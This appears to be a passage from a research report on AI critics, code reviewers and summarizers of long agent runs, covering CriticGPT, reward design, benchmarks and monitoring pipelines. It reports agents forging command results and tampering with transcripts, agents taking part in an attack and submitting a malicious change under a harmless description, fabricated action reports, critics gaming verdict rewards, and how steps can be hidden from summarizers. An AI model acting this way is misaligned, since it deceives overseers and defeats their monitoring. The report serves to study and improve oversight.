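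Planted errors can also exaggerate how often a model reaches the right answer without openly correcting a mistake in its reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of open models on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the mistake remained uncorrected in their reasoning, and they openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7%. Without inserted mistakes, every model gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases. Whether an error is planted also affects how often critics catch it. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had inserted.

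## Critics trained on bugs planted in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic, CriticGPT, on raters' judgements of competing critiques, rather than training it to imitate what raters would have written. They used RLHF much as OpenAI had for ChatGPT. CriticGPT was a GPT-4 model that reviewed code, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. The method is still worth studying closely because later critics have kept some parts of it and replaced others.

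CriticGPT reads a question and ChatGPT's answer and writes a list of comments, each attached to a quotation from the answer. In one example, a user wants a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory named `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function tests whether the file's full path starts with the text "/safedir", which also lets through files in a directory such as `/safedir-old`. CriticGPT quoted the line and pointed out the loophole. Another comment in the critique criticised the function for opening files only for reading, although the user never asked to write to them. A rater who reads this critique learns of a real security bug but also has to recognise that the second comment is a quibble.

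### From planted bug to trained critic

The questions and answers came from OpenAI's own RLHF data. The researchers kept answers in which at least half of the lines were Python, and these were short, at 300 to 400 tokens on average. Most of the training data then came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's answer to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if she had just found it in a code review. The researchers call this tampering.
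2. She runs an existing critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. She compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from her own bug descriptions. On scales from 1 to 7, she rates whether each critique includes the planted bug, whether it misses other severe problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, how concise it is and how good it is overall.
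4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
5. They train the critic with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so that its critiques score higher with the reward model.

Contractors did not always follow the rule in step 2, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find. It probably also made the comparisons more informative, because if a critic finds a bug every time, all its critiques get that part right and the contractor has less to choose between. During several months of data collection, the researchers replaced the critic in step 2 twice, so many of the bugs exploited weaknesses of ChatGPT and many others exploited those of an early CriticGPT.

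### Why a known bug makes ratings more reliable

Someone who compares two critiques of unfamiliar code faces the same difficulty as someone who rates the code itself. She may be unable to check an obscure claim, and she won't notice a serious bug that both critiques missed, so she may prefer the critique that is better written. Many answers also contain no serious bug, and comparing critiques of those answers teaches the critic little about finding one.

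The most important question about a critique is whether it mentions the planted bug, and the contractor who planted the bug can answer this by reading the critique. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Contractors also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a planted bug than when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated answers, where they often disagreed.

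The researchers also trained critics only on comparisons about unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rather than people evaluated them. The researchers suspect that the noisier ratings produced a worse reward model. In Saunders and colleagues' data, a flaw the rater overlooked counted as "no flaw", and knowing about a planted bug prevents that mistake for that one bug. This knowledge helps a contractor much less in deciding whether a critique's other claims are true, which may be one reason invented problems were harder to get rid of than missed ones.

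To check whether contractors had left a giveaway trace in the code they altered, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators, models that predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small discriminators struggled. Unexpectedly, in the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, had found that models working on summaries were better at recognising flaws with yes-or-no scores than at explaining them in written critiques. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that a discriminator does not capture all of a model's information about a flaw.

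### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Researchers describe this trade-off using recall, the share of real flaws that a critic reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws.

The critic trained with reinforcement learning alone invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on natural bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors seldom planted. To get longer critiques without simply accepting more false claims, the researchers added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which runs each time the critic reviews an answer.

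FSBS relies on the critique's format. Every comment follows a quotation, called a highlight, and every quotation opens with the same marker. Adding the marker to the end of a critique forces the model to quote another passage and comment on it, even if it would otherwise have stopped. The search then runs as follows:

1. Add the marker and sample four continuations.
2. Keep the two that score highest with the reward model.
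3. Add the marker to each of these two and sample four continuations from each.
4. Repeat the selection and sampling until there have been four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28 candidates. From all of these, the procedure selects the critique with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × number of highlights,

where rm_score is the reward model's score.

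Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.5 and one with five comments scores 0.9. Adding a modifier of 0.1 for each comment brings the totals to 1.7 and 1.4, so the short critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and the long one ranks higher. An extra comment is worth including only if it lowers the score by less than the modifier. A low modifier therefore keeps only comments that the reward model rates well, so the critic misses more bugs. Raising it lets in more doubtful comments, some of which identify real bugs and some of which are false.

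The researchers tried four settings, which produced two, three, four and five comments on average, and used the four-comment setting for their main results. Developers could choose a different balance for each use without new training. But the search could not replace the training. When the researchers applied it to ordinary ChatGPT with the same reward model, the critiques became more comprehensive but did not reach high precision.

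McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for raters. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of RLHF data at each setting and train a model on each, which they considered too expensive.

### How CriticGPT compared with paid reviewers

The researchers tested critics on planted bugs held out of training and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a rater had already caught. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, as one would expect given how they were collected.

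The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, which they did in only 4% of cases. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On natural bugs, with ties counted as half a win, the results were:

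| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided person | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against an unaided person | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The first and last rows clear up a small confusion about the study's best-known figure, 63%. The paper's abstract gives it for critiques by models compared with critiques by people, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives it for CriticGPT compared with ChatGPT.

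The advantage was larger on planted bugs. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than people did. But CriticGPT had trained on such bugs, so the natural bugs are the fairer test. McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons why the contractors caught fewer bugs, in order of importance: they wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some bugs were hard. Since more comments catch more bugs, part of the gap may be due to how much people wrote rather than how well they could review. The researchers also thought some people could certainly outperform the models.

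In the test of human-critic teams, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided people. So the people mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments. A more cautious setting of CriticGPT could also have removed false comments, but it would have lost more real ones, and no setting achieved as good a balance between the two as the teams did.

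All the code in both test sets had a known bug. The figures for invented problems therefore cover only comments on flawed code, and the study does not report how often CriticGPT would lead a rater to reject sound code.

### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

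The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and the 6% has no such restriction, so the two rates do not show that the critic helped raters find four times as many problems. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, serious problems in 24% of that quarter would amount to 6% of the whole, no more than the second raters found without help. If it had reported problems in half of them, the figure would be 12%. McAleese and colleagues do not give the share of "flawless" answers in which the critic reported a problem.

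The contractors in the first group had also read an argument against the answer before judging it, and some may have believed an invented problem. In a better comparison, other raters would have judged the same answers without the critiques, and someone would have independently checked whether the problems were real.

The result is better evidence that a critic can help decide which answers to recheck. A contractor judged that about one in four of the answers it picked out had a serious problem. Reviewing the other three in four took a contractor's time and changed little. Selecting answers whose critiques scored highly with the reward model raised the share with serious problems and reduced the number of invented problems.

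### Whether better critiques lead to better models

OpenAI wanted critics to help raters supply better training data, so that models would write better code. McAleese and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They noted that it might not, because a critic can remove some of the raters' biases but add its own. For example, if a critic regularly objected to a harmless programming style, raters who followed it would train the model to avoid that style.

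One experiment directly tested whether critiques lead raters to correct verdicts. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs. It was an early critic used without FSBS, so a stronger one might have done better.

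The code in the main experiments was also short and contained in a single answer. Real bugs can be spread over many lines or files, so no single quotation captures them, and an agent may change a whole codebase. OpenAI said in its announcement that problems invented by the critic sometimes led its trainers to make labelling mistakes, but that it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its rating process.

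The remaining limitation of the training data is that people who set out to plant a bug do not make the same mistakes as a model trying to write correct code. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs instead.

### Getting more natural bugs

Others have since taken up that suggestion, mostly to train agents that repair code. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, argue that deliberate bugs differ from those that arise in ordinary development, so they ask an agent to add a feature to software and collect the cases where it accidentally breaks the software's tests. Training on 1,200 examples from their collection gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 from others. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains its bug-planting model on real repairs in reverse, from the corrected code to the faulty version. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through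 Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent plants bugs for another to repair, and the first agent's reward depends on how valid and difficult the bugs are.

Some planted bugs now look realistic. In *WitnessGym* (2026), two models had difficulty telling bugs planted in Java projects from historical ones in blind comparisons. But a bug can look natural and still be easier to catch. Mahmud's reviewers missed fewer planted bugs than real ones, so a critic's score on planted bugs may overstate how well it catches real ones.

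### Rewarding critics for evidence that runs

Code, unlike a summary, can be run, so several newer critics are trained at least partly on test results instead of the contractor's rating. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic that judges whether a coding agent completed its task. The critic gets a reward of +1 when its yes-or-no verdict agrees with the unit tests, which are small programs that check the code's behaviour, and −1 when it disagrees. No rater is involved in this reward, so the critic gains nothing by being persuasive.

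A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts can do well without examining the programs. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), 85% of the programs in the training data were wrong, so a critic could earn a high reward by rejecting almost all of them. In a trial run with this reward, the critic's training reward rose while its accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers then changed the reward so that a correct rejection earned little unless the critic also supplied a counterexample, an input that makes the program fail when run.

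This suits a rater well, because she can run the counterexample herself. But training doesn't reward the critic for a correct written diagnosis and only penalizes an overlong one, so it gives the rater little reason to trust the diagnosis beyond what the counterexample proves.

The researchers also faced a tradeoff between missed flaws and false alarms. When they penalized the critic for accepting wrong programs, its acceptances became more trustworthy, but it also rejected more correct programs. They left the penalty out of the final version. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance after training with LENGTH_MODIFIER, whereas the penalty sets it during training.

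Other projects extend the idea to whole repositories, which contain all the files of a software project. The model in *ExecCritic* (2026) reads a bug report, explores the repository and writes a test. It earns reward if the test separates correct repairs from incorrect ones. *CIVER* (2026) describes a way to check a written critique by repairing the alleged defect. A valid critique's score should fall after that repair but hardly change after an unrelated edit to the code.

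Many useful review comments concern things that no test covers, such as unclear code. For these, *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a reviewer for covering the items on a checklist derived from reference reviews. It also penalizes excessive length, since a reviewer could cover more items by writing more. CriticGPT's training had made its critiques too short, so LENGTH_MODIFIER favored longer ones instead.

### Testing whether a critic names the real error

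To test whether a critic rejects flawed work for the right reason, researchers need to know what the error is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains questions with long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or recorded the error in it.

The errors in the medical exam questions are genuine mistakes by models. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to the science questions, and models produced the flawed mathematical solutions.

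A critic must first decide whether a solution is correct or flawed and then, if it is flawed, identify the error that the expert identified. Because the collection includes correct solutions, both false alarms and missed flaws lower the score on the first task. Recchia and colleagues report this score as F1, which combines precision and recall for detecting correct solutions and is 1 for a perfect critic. For the second task, a Claude model compared the critic's explanation with the expert's.

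The table gives the best result by any model on each task, so one row may combine two models.

| Material | Right verdict (F1) | Named the error | Human experts named the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| Mathematical problems | 0.87 | 87% | – |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but the wrong reasons | – | 40% | 26% |

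The strongest models differed less in their verdicts than in how well they identified errors. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the error, so a test of verdicts alone would not have shown the difference.

The last row is closest to what a rater does when she reads a critique. A model or person receives an argument that correctly classifies a program as right or wrong but does not correctly identify what is wrong with it, and has to find the fault in the argument. The best model, from 2025, found it in 40% of cases and a human expert in 26%. Recchia and colleagues warn that experts often disagreed with each other on these items, so some of the apparent failures may be matters of opinion. Even so, reasoning seems especially hard to check when it leads to the right conclusion.

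The scores for naming errors also depend on how precisely anyone can locate an error. The researchers gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question and asked it to find the first error. It agreed with the expert in 78.5% of cases. Models therefore miss some errors that they could find if given the correct solution, and some of their apparent failures are disagreements about where a solution first goes wrong.

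A second model could also check a critic's comments before the rater sees them. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with comments on real software projects. The researchers made most of the invalid comments by altering valid ones, for example by reversing the claim, naming the wrong function or attaching the comment to the wrong part of the code. GLM-5.3, the best general model they tested, approved 98.7% of the valid comments but caught only 20.8% of the invalid ones. A smaller model they trained for the task approved just as many valid comments and caught 37.7% of the invalid ones. A filter like this would remove few valid comments but leave most of the invalid ones for the rater.

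### Code reviewers in use

By late 2025 OpenAI had a successor to CriticGPT in daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe this reviewer, which is part of Codex, the company's coding agent. It reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI, and in October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. The researchers considered CriticGPT unsuitable for this work. The new reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, and both abilities helped it find more critical bugs with fewer false alarms. OpenAI still offers the product and recommends GPT-5.5 for it in *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*.

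Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall, on the grounds that developers stop using a reviewer that often bothers them for nothing. They want comments for which the following value is high:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

C_saved is the harm that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the effort of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further harm that an incorrect one does. Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 5 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes just as long. If a bug could bring down an important service, a comment is worth making even with a very small chance of being right.

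The best balance also depends on who or what receives the comments. During training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer automatic checks that catch as many errors as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. A deployed reviewer has to save people's attention. A critic for human raters has to do both, because it is meant to improve training data but a person has to check every comment it makes.

Evaluating such a reviewer requires knowing which comments are right. Trębacz, in a talk with the same title, said that even very experienced engineers found this hard to judge when the code wasn't theirs. She sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that it was correct. OpenAI therefore also tracks whether developers change their code in response to comments. They did so after 52.7% of comments overall. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests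 that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. A change suggests that the developer found the comment useful, but it does not prove that there was a bug.

The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to write code with problems that its own reviews miss. Trębacz and colleagues see no sign of this so far in the rates at which comments lead to changes, but they say they have no clean way to measure it. In one test, when they gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known problems fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code.

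Figures from outside OpenAI are less favourable. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI code reviewer, and developers' replies up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest with colleagues. The most common reason for rejection was that the problem didn't exist, and these false alarms made up about 24% of all comments. Many other rejected comments were technically valid but went against a deliberate choice, such as leaving out error handling in a prototype.

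These percentages may not hold for all of CodeRabbit's comments. Developers had replied to only 9% of its comments in the selected projects, and someone who accepts a suggestion may not reply. A language model also classified most of the replies, with instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless it showed agreement or brought in a colleague. Over the two years, the share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month.

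Developers' reactions cannot reveal the bugs that a reviewer missed, so researchers again need known bugs to measure those. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that reviewers told to look for every hidden problem could bury the real ones among false reports. For their second version, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), they traced 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, and asked AI reviewers to review those pull requests. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful.

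Other models judged these reviews, and absolute scores varied with the judge. Newer reviewers may also do better. But when a reviewer detects only a third of bugs, a review that reports none is weak evidence that the code has none. Trębacz and colleagues worry that developers will treat such a review as a guarantee. Suppose one pull request in five contains a serious bug, and a reviewer reports a third of these bugs and never raises a false alarm. Of the pull requests in which it reports no bugs, one in seven still contains a serious one.

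## Summaries of long agent runs

A summary of a long agent run is harder to check than a comment on a pull request, which a developer can compare with the code. An agent that has worked for hours leaves far more to look at, and some of what matters may not be in its final output. For example, a migrated database can pass every check even though the only backup is gone. A rater usually reads a state summary instead of most of the trajectory, so a mistake in the summary is likely to cause a mistake in her verdict.

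### Who writes the summary, and from what

The agent can summarize its own work when it finishes. The developer can also give the log to a different model, or to another copy of the same model that has no memory of the run.

An outside author often has only the trajectory to work from. It shows the final state of the system only if some action inspected that state. If the agent never listed the files on the new server, the author can't tell from the trajectory whether they are all there.

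| Evidence | The agent itself | Another copy, or a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Those it still has in view | Those in the log |
| Tool results | Those it still has in view | Those in the log, if nobody shortened them |
| Final state | Only what it checked | Only what the agent checked, unless the author can inspect the system too |
| Written reasoning | What it still has in view | Only if the developer supplies it |

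The first column is incomplete because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a run of millions of tokens doesn't fit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mentions an agent that lost part of its history in a reset and then found messages it did not remember sending. That agent could hardly have covered those messages in a final report.

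Agents also report work they never did. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* refers to an investigation of the tendency of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, to "hallucinate fabricated actions". A sentence such as "I ran the full test suite and everything passed" looks the same whether or not the tests ran, so the rater needs the log, or someone who has read it, to tell the difference.

If another copy of the agent and a different model summarize a run from the same log, they have the same information but may interpret it differently. The copy is more likely to share the agent's misunderstandings, and it may miss the agent's errors much as some critics in *AudioProcessBench* missed their own. Whether the copy would also benefit from flattering the agent is a separate question.

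The log can also be wrong. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied runs in which some agents had learned to forge the recorded results of their own commands, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained such a forgery. Those METR found were all small tests and easy to spot, but a summarizer that treats tool results as accurate would report a more convincing forgery as fact.

### Summarizing the summaries

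When the material is too long for one context window, developers use hierarchical summarization:

1. Split the material into parts that fit, such as stretches of one log or separate runs.
2. Summarize each part.
3. Put a group of these summaries together and summarize the group.
4. Repeat the third step until the result is short enough for a person to read.

Anthropic built a summarization system to monitor computer use after it gave its Claude models the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that some misuse is invisible in a single interaction. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The system first summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few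 hundred tokens that describe what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. Hundreds of these summaries fit in one context window, so a model can combine them into a report, usually on a single user. The report includes a harm rating, which staff use to decide what to review.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, alliances and frequent betrayal. Each game produced about 50,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced each game to a timeline of about 10,000 tokens, then combined the timelines of 36 games from the same stage of training into one summary of about the same length.

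The first step shortens the material by a factor of 5 and the second by a factor of 36, or 180 in total. Those 36 games contained 1.8 million tokens. The final summary covers each game's moves, messages and private reasoning in an average of 280 tokens, or about 200 words. Claude Opus 4.5 then read 50 such summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about what had changed during training.

### How a decisive step gets lost

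Suppose one step decides whether a run was acceptable, for example the deletion of a backup. The summarizer keeps it in the first pass with probability 0.9, and two later merges each keep it with probability 0.8. It reaches the rater with probability

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576.

Although each pass looks fairly dependable, the rater never learns of the step in about 42% of cases. If the verdict depends on two such facts, for example that the agent deleted the backup and that the new copy was incomplete, she learns both only about a third of the time (0.576² ≈ 0.33).

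This calculation assumes that the passes are independent and that every step has the same chance of surviving a given pass. Real summarizers keep what looks important, so a step that is more likely to be dropped in the first pass is also more likely to be dropped in later ones. Suppose that half of all decisive steps are conspicuous and always survive, while the other half survive the first pass with probability 0.8 and each merge with probability 0.6. The average survival rates are still 0.9 for the first pass and 0.8 for each merge. But after two merges, an inconspicuous step reaches the rater with probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288, half the original figure.

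A step that an agent has deliberately made inconspicuous would be even more likely to be lost. If the agent deletes the backup with a script named "cleanup", the deletion may appear in the first summary as "removed temporary files" and not appear in the next at all. Later passes can't recover it, because their only input is the earlier summaries. An agent that knows what the summarizer looks for can also hide such steps more easily. Sumers and colleagues withhold their exact prompt to reduce the risk of attacks on the summarizer.

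Repetition, by contrast, makes a behaviour more likely to reach the reader. If the same behaviour occurs five times and each occurrence has an independent 0.576 chance of reaching the reader, at least one does so about 99% of the time. Hierarchical summarization is therefore much better suited to finding patterns, such as a click farm or a gradual change over training, than a single decisive step. Anthropic and Yan et al. were both looking for patterns, but a rater who has to judge one run is often looking for a single step.

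One way around the merges is to have a model answer a specific question about every full transcript. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that can do this, made by the research organisation Transluce. Docent summarizes the key steps of a run and points out moments such as mistakes and unexpected actions, and it also searches a whole collection of runs for whatever the user describes. Transluce explains that, in the current version, a model reads each original transcript separately with one question, for instance whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a second step groups the answers by cause. If the model notices nine out of ten instances, that rate doesn't fall through repeated summarizing, although the grouping step can still hide an instance the model noticed.

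The weakness is that someone has to think of the question. AI systems can help with that too. Transluce now has an agent that sorts failures into ever narrower categories until each is specific enough to act on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) advises researchers who scan transcripts automatically to validate the scanner on a subset of its results.

### When there is too much to read

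METR's investigation had to rely on such summaries for almost everything. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged messages and took part in an attack on another company. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one METR contractor, examine the records at its offices for a total of six days.

The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than 30 years to read them all. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents of their own. About 5% of the agents under investigation were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were, as far as METR could tell, an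 internal OpenAI model, so most of the summaries described the work of a different model from the one that wrote them.

The main method resembled Docent's. METR asked twelve questions about the full set of transcripts, such as whether an agent had tried to deceive people or alter its own records. For each stretch of log, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant entries, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, investigated some transcripts further and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers read these reports, along with many of the original messages and selected passages from the transcripts.

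The reports came to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve questions, the researchers didn't have time to make much use of the analysis of the full set. The summaries had become too long to read, so the people who relied on them could see only part of the summaries, just as they could see only part of the original runs.

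METR could check two of these tasks against known answers, and the results were good. Neither task required an opinion about what an agent had been doing. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers devised a way to estimate them, with considerable help from the agents. When they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each, the typical error was 12 seconds. The agents also traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that had produced them.

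On questions that did, METR's verdict was much harsher. The researchers believed that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They also thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. Both claims seem right, and anyone who needs a state summary usually faces the same choice between an unreliable account and none.

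A summary's contents also depend on which logs the summarizer gets. METR began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts METR had by its second visit held only about 30% of the relevant activity, so even a flawless summary of them would have left out most of it. The researchers didn't get a nearly complete set until their third visit.

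### Four ways a summary can mislead

A summary can omit something that happened, invent something that didn't, interpret an ambiguous event favourably, or fail to mention that the agent skipped a step it should have taken. These failures need different remedies.

Compression doesn't always cause the omissions described above. METR's first search for deception missed the forged command results. A later search specifically for agents that tampered with their transcripts led to at least 96 successful cases. The model had the evidence during the first search too, but it was answering a slightly different question.

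Yan and colleagues found some of their pipeline's omissions by also running a second method, which detects recurring patterns in a model's internal activations as it reads the games. It showed that the agents increasingly played the part of an emperor, with royal titles and references to Napoleon, and corrected themselves more often in mid-thought. The summarizer largely missed both habits. The first-stage prompt called for the exact text of every message successfully sent, so the royal titles should have reached the timelines. A later stage probably dropped them.

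Invented events are easier to find because they don't appear in the log where they should. One of METR's analysis agents reported a number of made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The rater misses a flaw if the summarizer invents a success, or raises a false alarm if it invents a misdeed.

A summary can be too favourable to the agent and still pass a check against the log, since every event in it may be real. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one run, an agent had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR then asked another analysis agent, using the same model, to review the case. The second agent did not correct the bias and if anything went further, replying that the first account might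 have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had misled anyone on purpose.

One possible reason the summaries were charitable is that transcripts are full of the agent's own explanations. This reasoning helps a summarizer work out why the agent did something, but it can also be biased in the agent's favor. METR did not test whether removing the reasoning would have made the summaries less charitable. Removing it would also have discarded some of the best evidence that the agents knew they were acting outside their task.

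The last failure concerns steps that are missing from the log because the agent never took them. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a safety-critical step that the task required but the agent did not take. In one example, an agent had to add a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. It changed the code, saw the relevant tests pass and stopped. It never added the server check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login would keep working after it should have expired. A summary could report that the agent added the option and that the tests passed, with no false statement and no event left out, and still not mention the missing check.

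Such cases were common on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether a coding agent's program works and whether it is secure. Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the security failures in runs that had passed the functional tests.

| Share of runs that | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| failed the security tests | 75.82% | 80.77% |
| failed and included a forbidden action | 33.52% | 30.00% |
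| failed and left an obligation unfulfilled | 45.60% | 56.92% |

The benchmark consists of tasks where security matters, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. Most of the 5,684 runs that Feng and colleagues collected on more general software tasks contained nothing relevant to safety. The table does show that an account of everything the agent did wrong could leave out most of the problem.

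To test whether models can notice these gaps, the researchers assembled 240 runs, half of them with missing steps, and had two experienced engineers correct the labels. Given the task and the complete trajectory, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 48.97% of the missing steps, the highest share among 14 models, and produced exactly the right list in 9.17% of cases. A model that Feng and colleagues trained for the purpose on 40,000 synthetic examples identified 57.52% of the missing steps and produced the right list in 21.67% of cases. Models did worse when a step became necessary early in the run and when several steps were missing, both of which are likely in long runs. The engineers agreed on the complete list in only 82.2% of cases before they discussed their differences.

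These models read full logs, and their only task was to find what was missing. A summarizer with a general instruction to describe the run will probably do no better, and a rater who sees only its summary has even less information.

### Keeping the summarizer to what it can observe

One way to try to stop a summarizer from inventing details or reading a run too favourably is to forbid interpretation. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a summary with four fields: the goal of the task, the files and other context the agent explored, the edits it made, and an overview of the path it took. The prompt tells the summarizer to describe observable actions and edits, and not to infer whether the work is correct or what the agent was thinking. The summarizer receives the action steps, the agent's submitted code change and a reference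 solution, which is included only to help it identify the relevant files.

The other prompts leave more to the summarizer's judgement:

| Pipeline | What the summary must contain | What the summarizer has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Goal, context explored, edits, path taken | As little as possible |
| Yan and colleagues, first stage | A timeline of each game, with the exact text of messages and diary entries | Which other events matter |
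| Sumers and colleagues | The user's intent, real-world outcomes, possible harm | Intent and harm |

For the agent that moved a customer database, a prompt like Duan and colleagues' might produce this summary: "Copied records to the new server. Ran nine checks; seven passed. Deleted the old copy." A freer prompt might produce "Successfully migrated the database, with two minor checks outstanding, and cleaned up afterwards." Both summaries cover the same facts, but the second also contains judgments that the rater was supposed to make: that the migration was a success, that the failed checks are minor, and that the deletion was tidying up.

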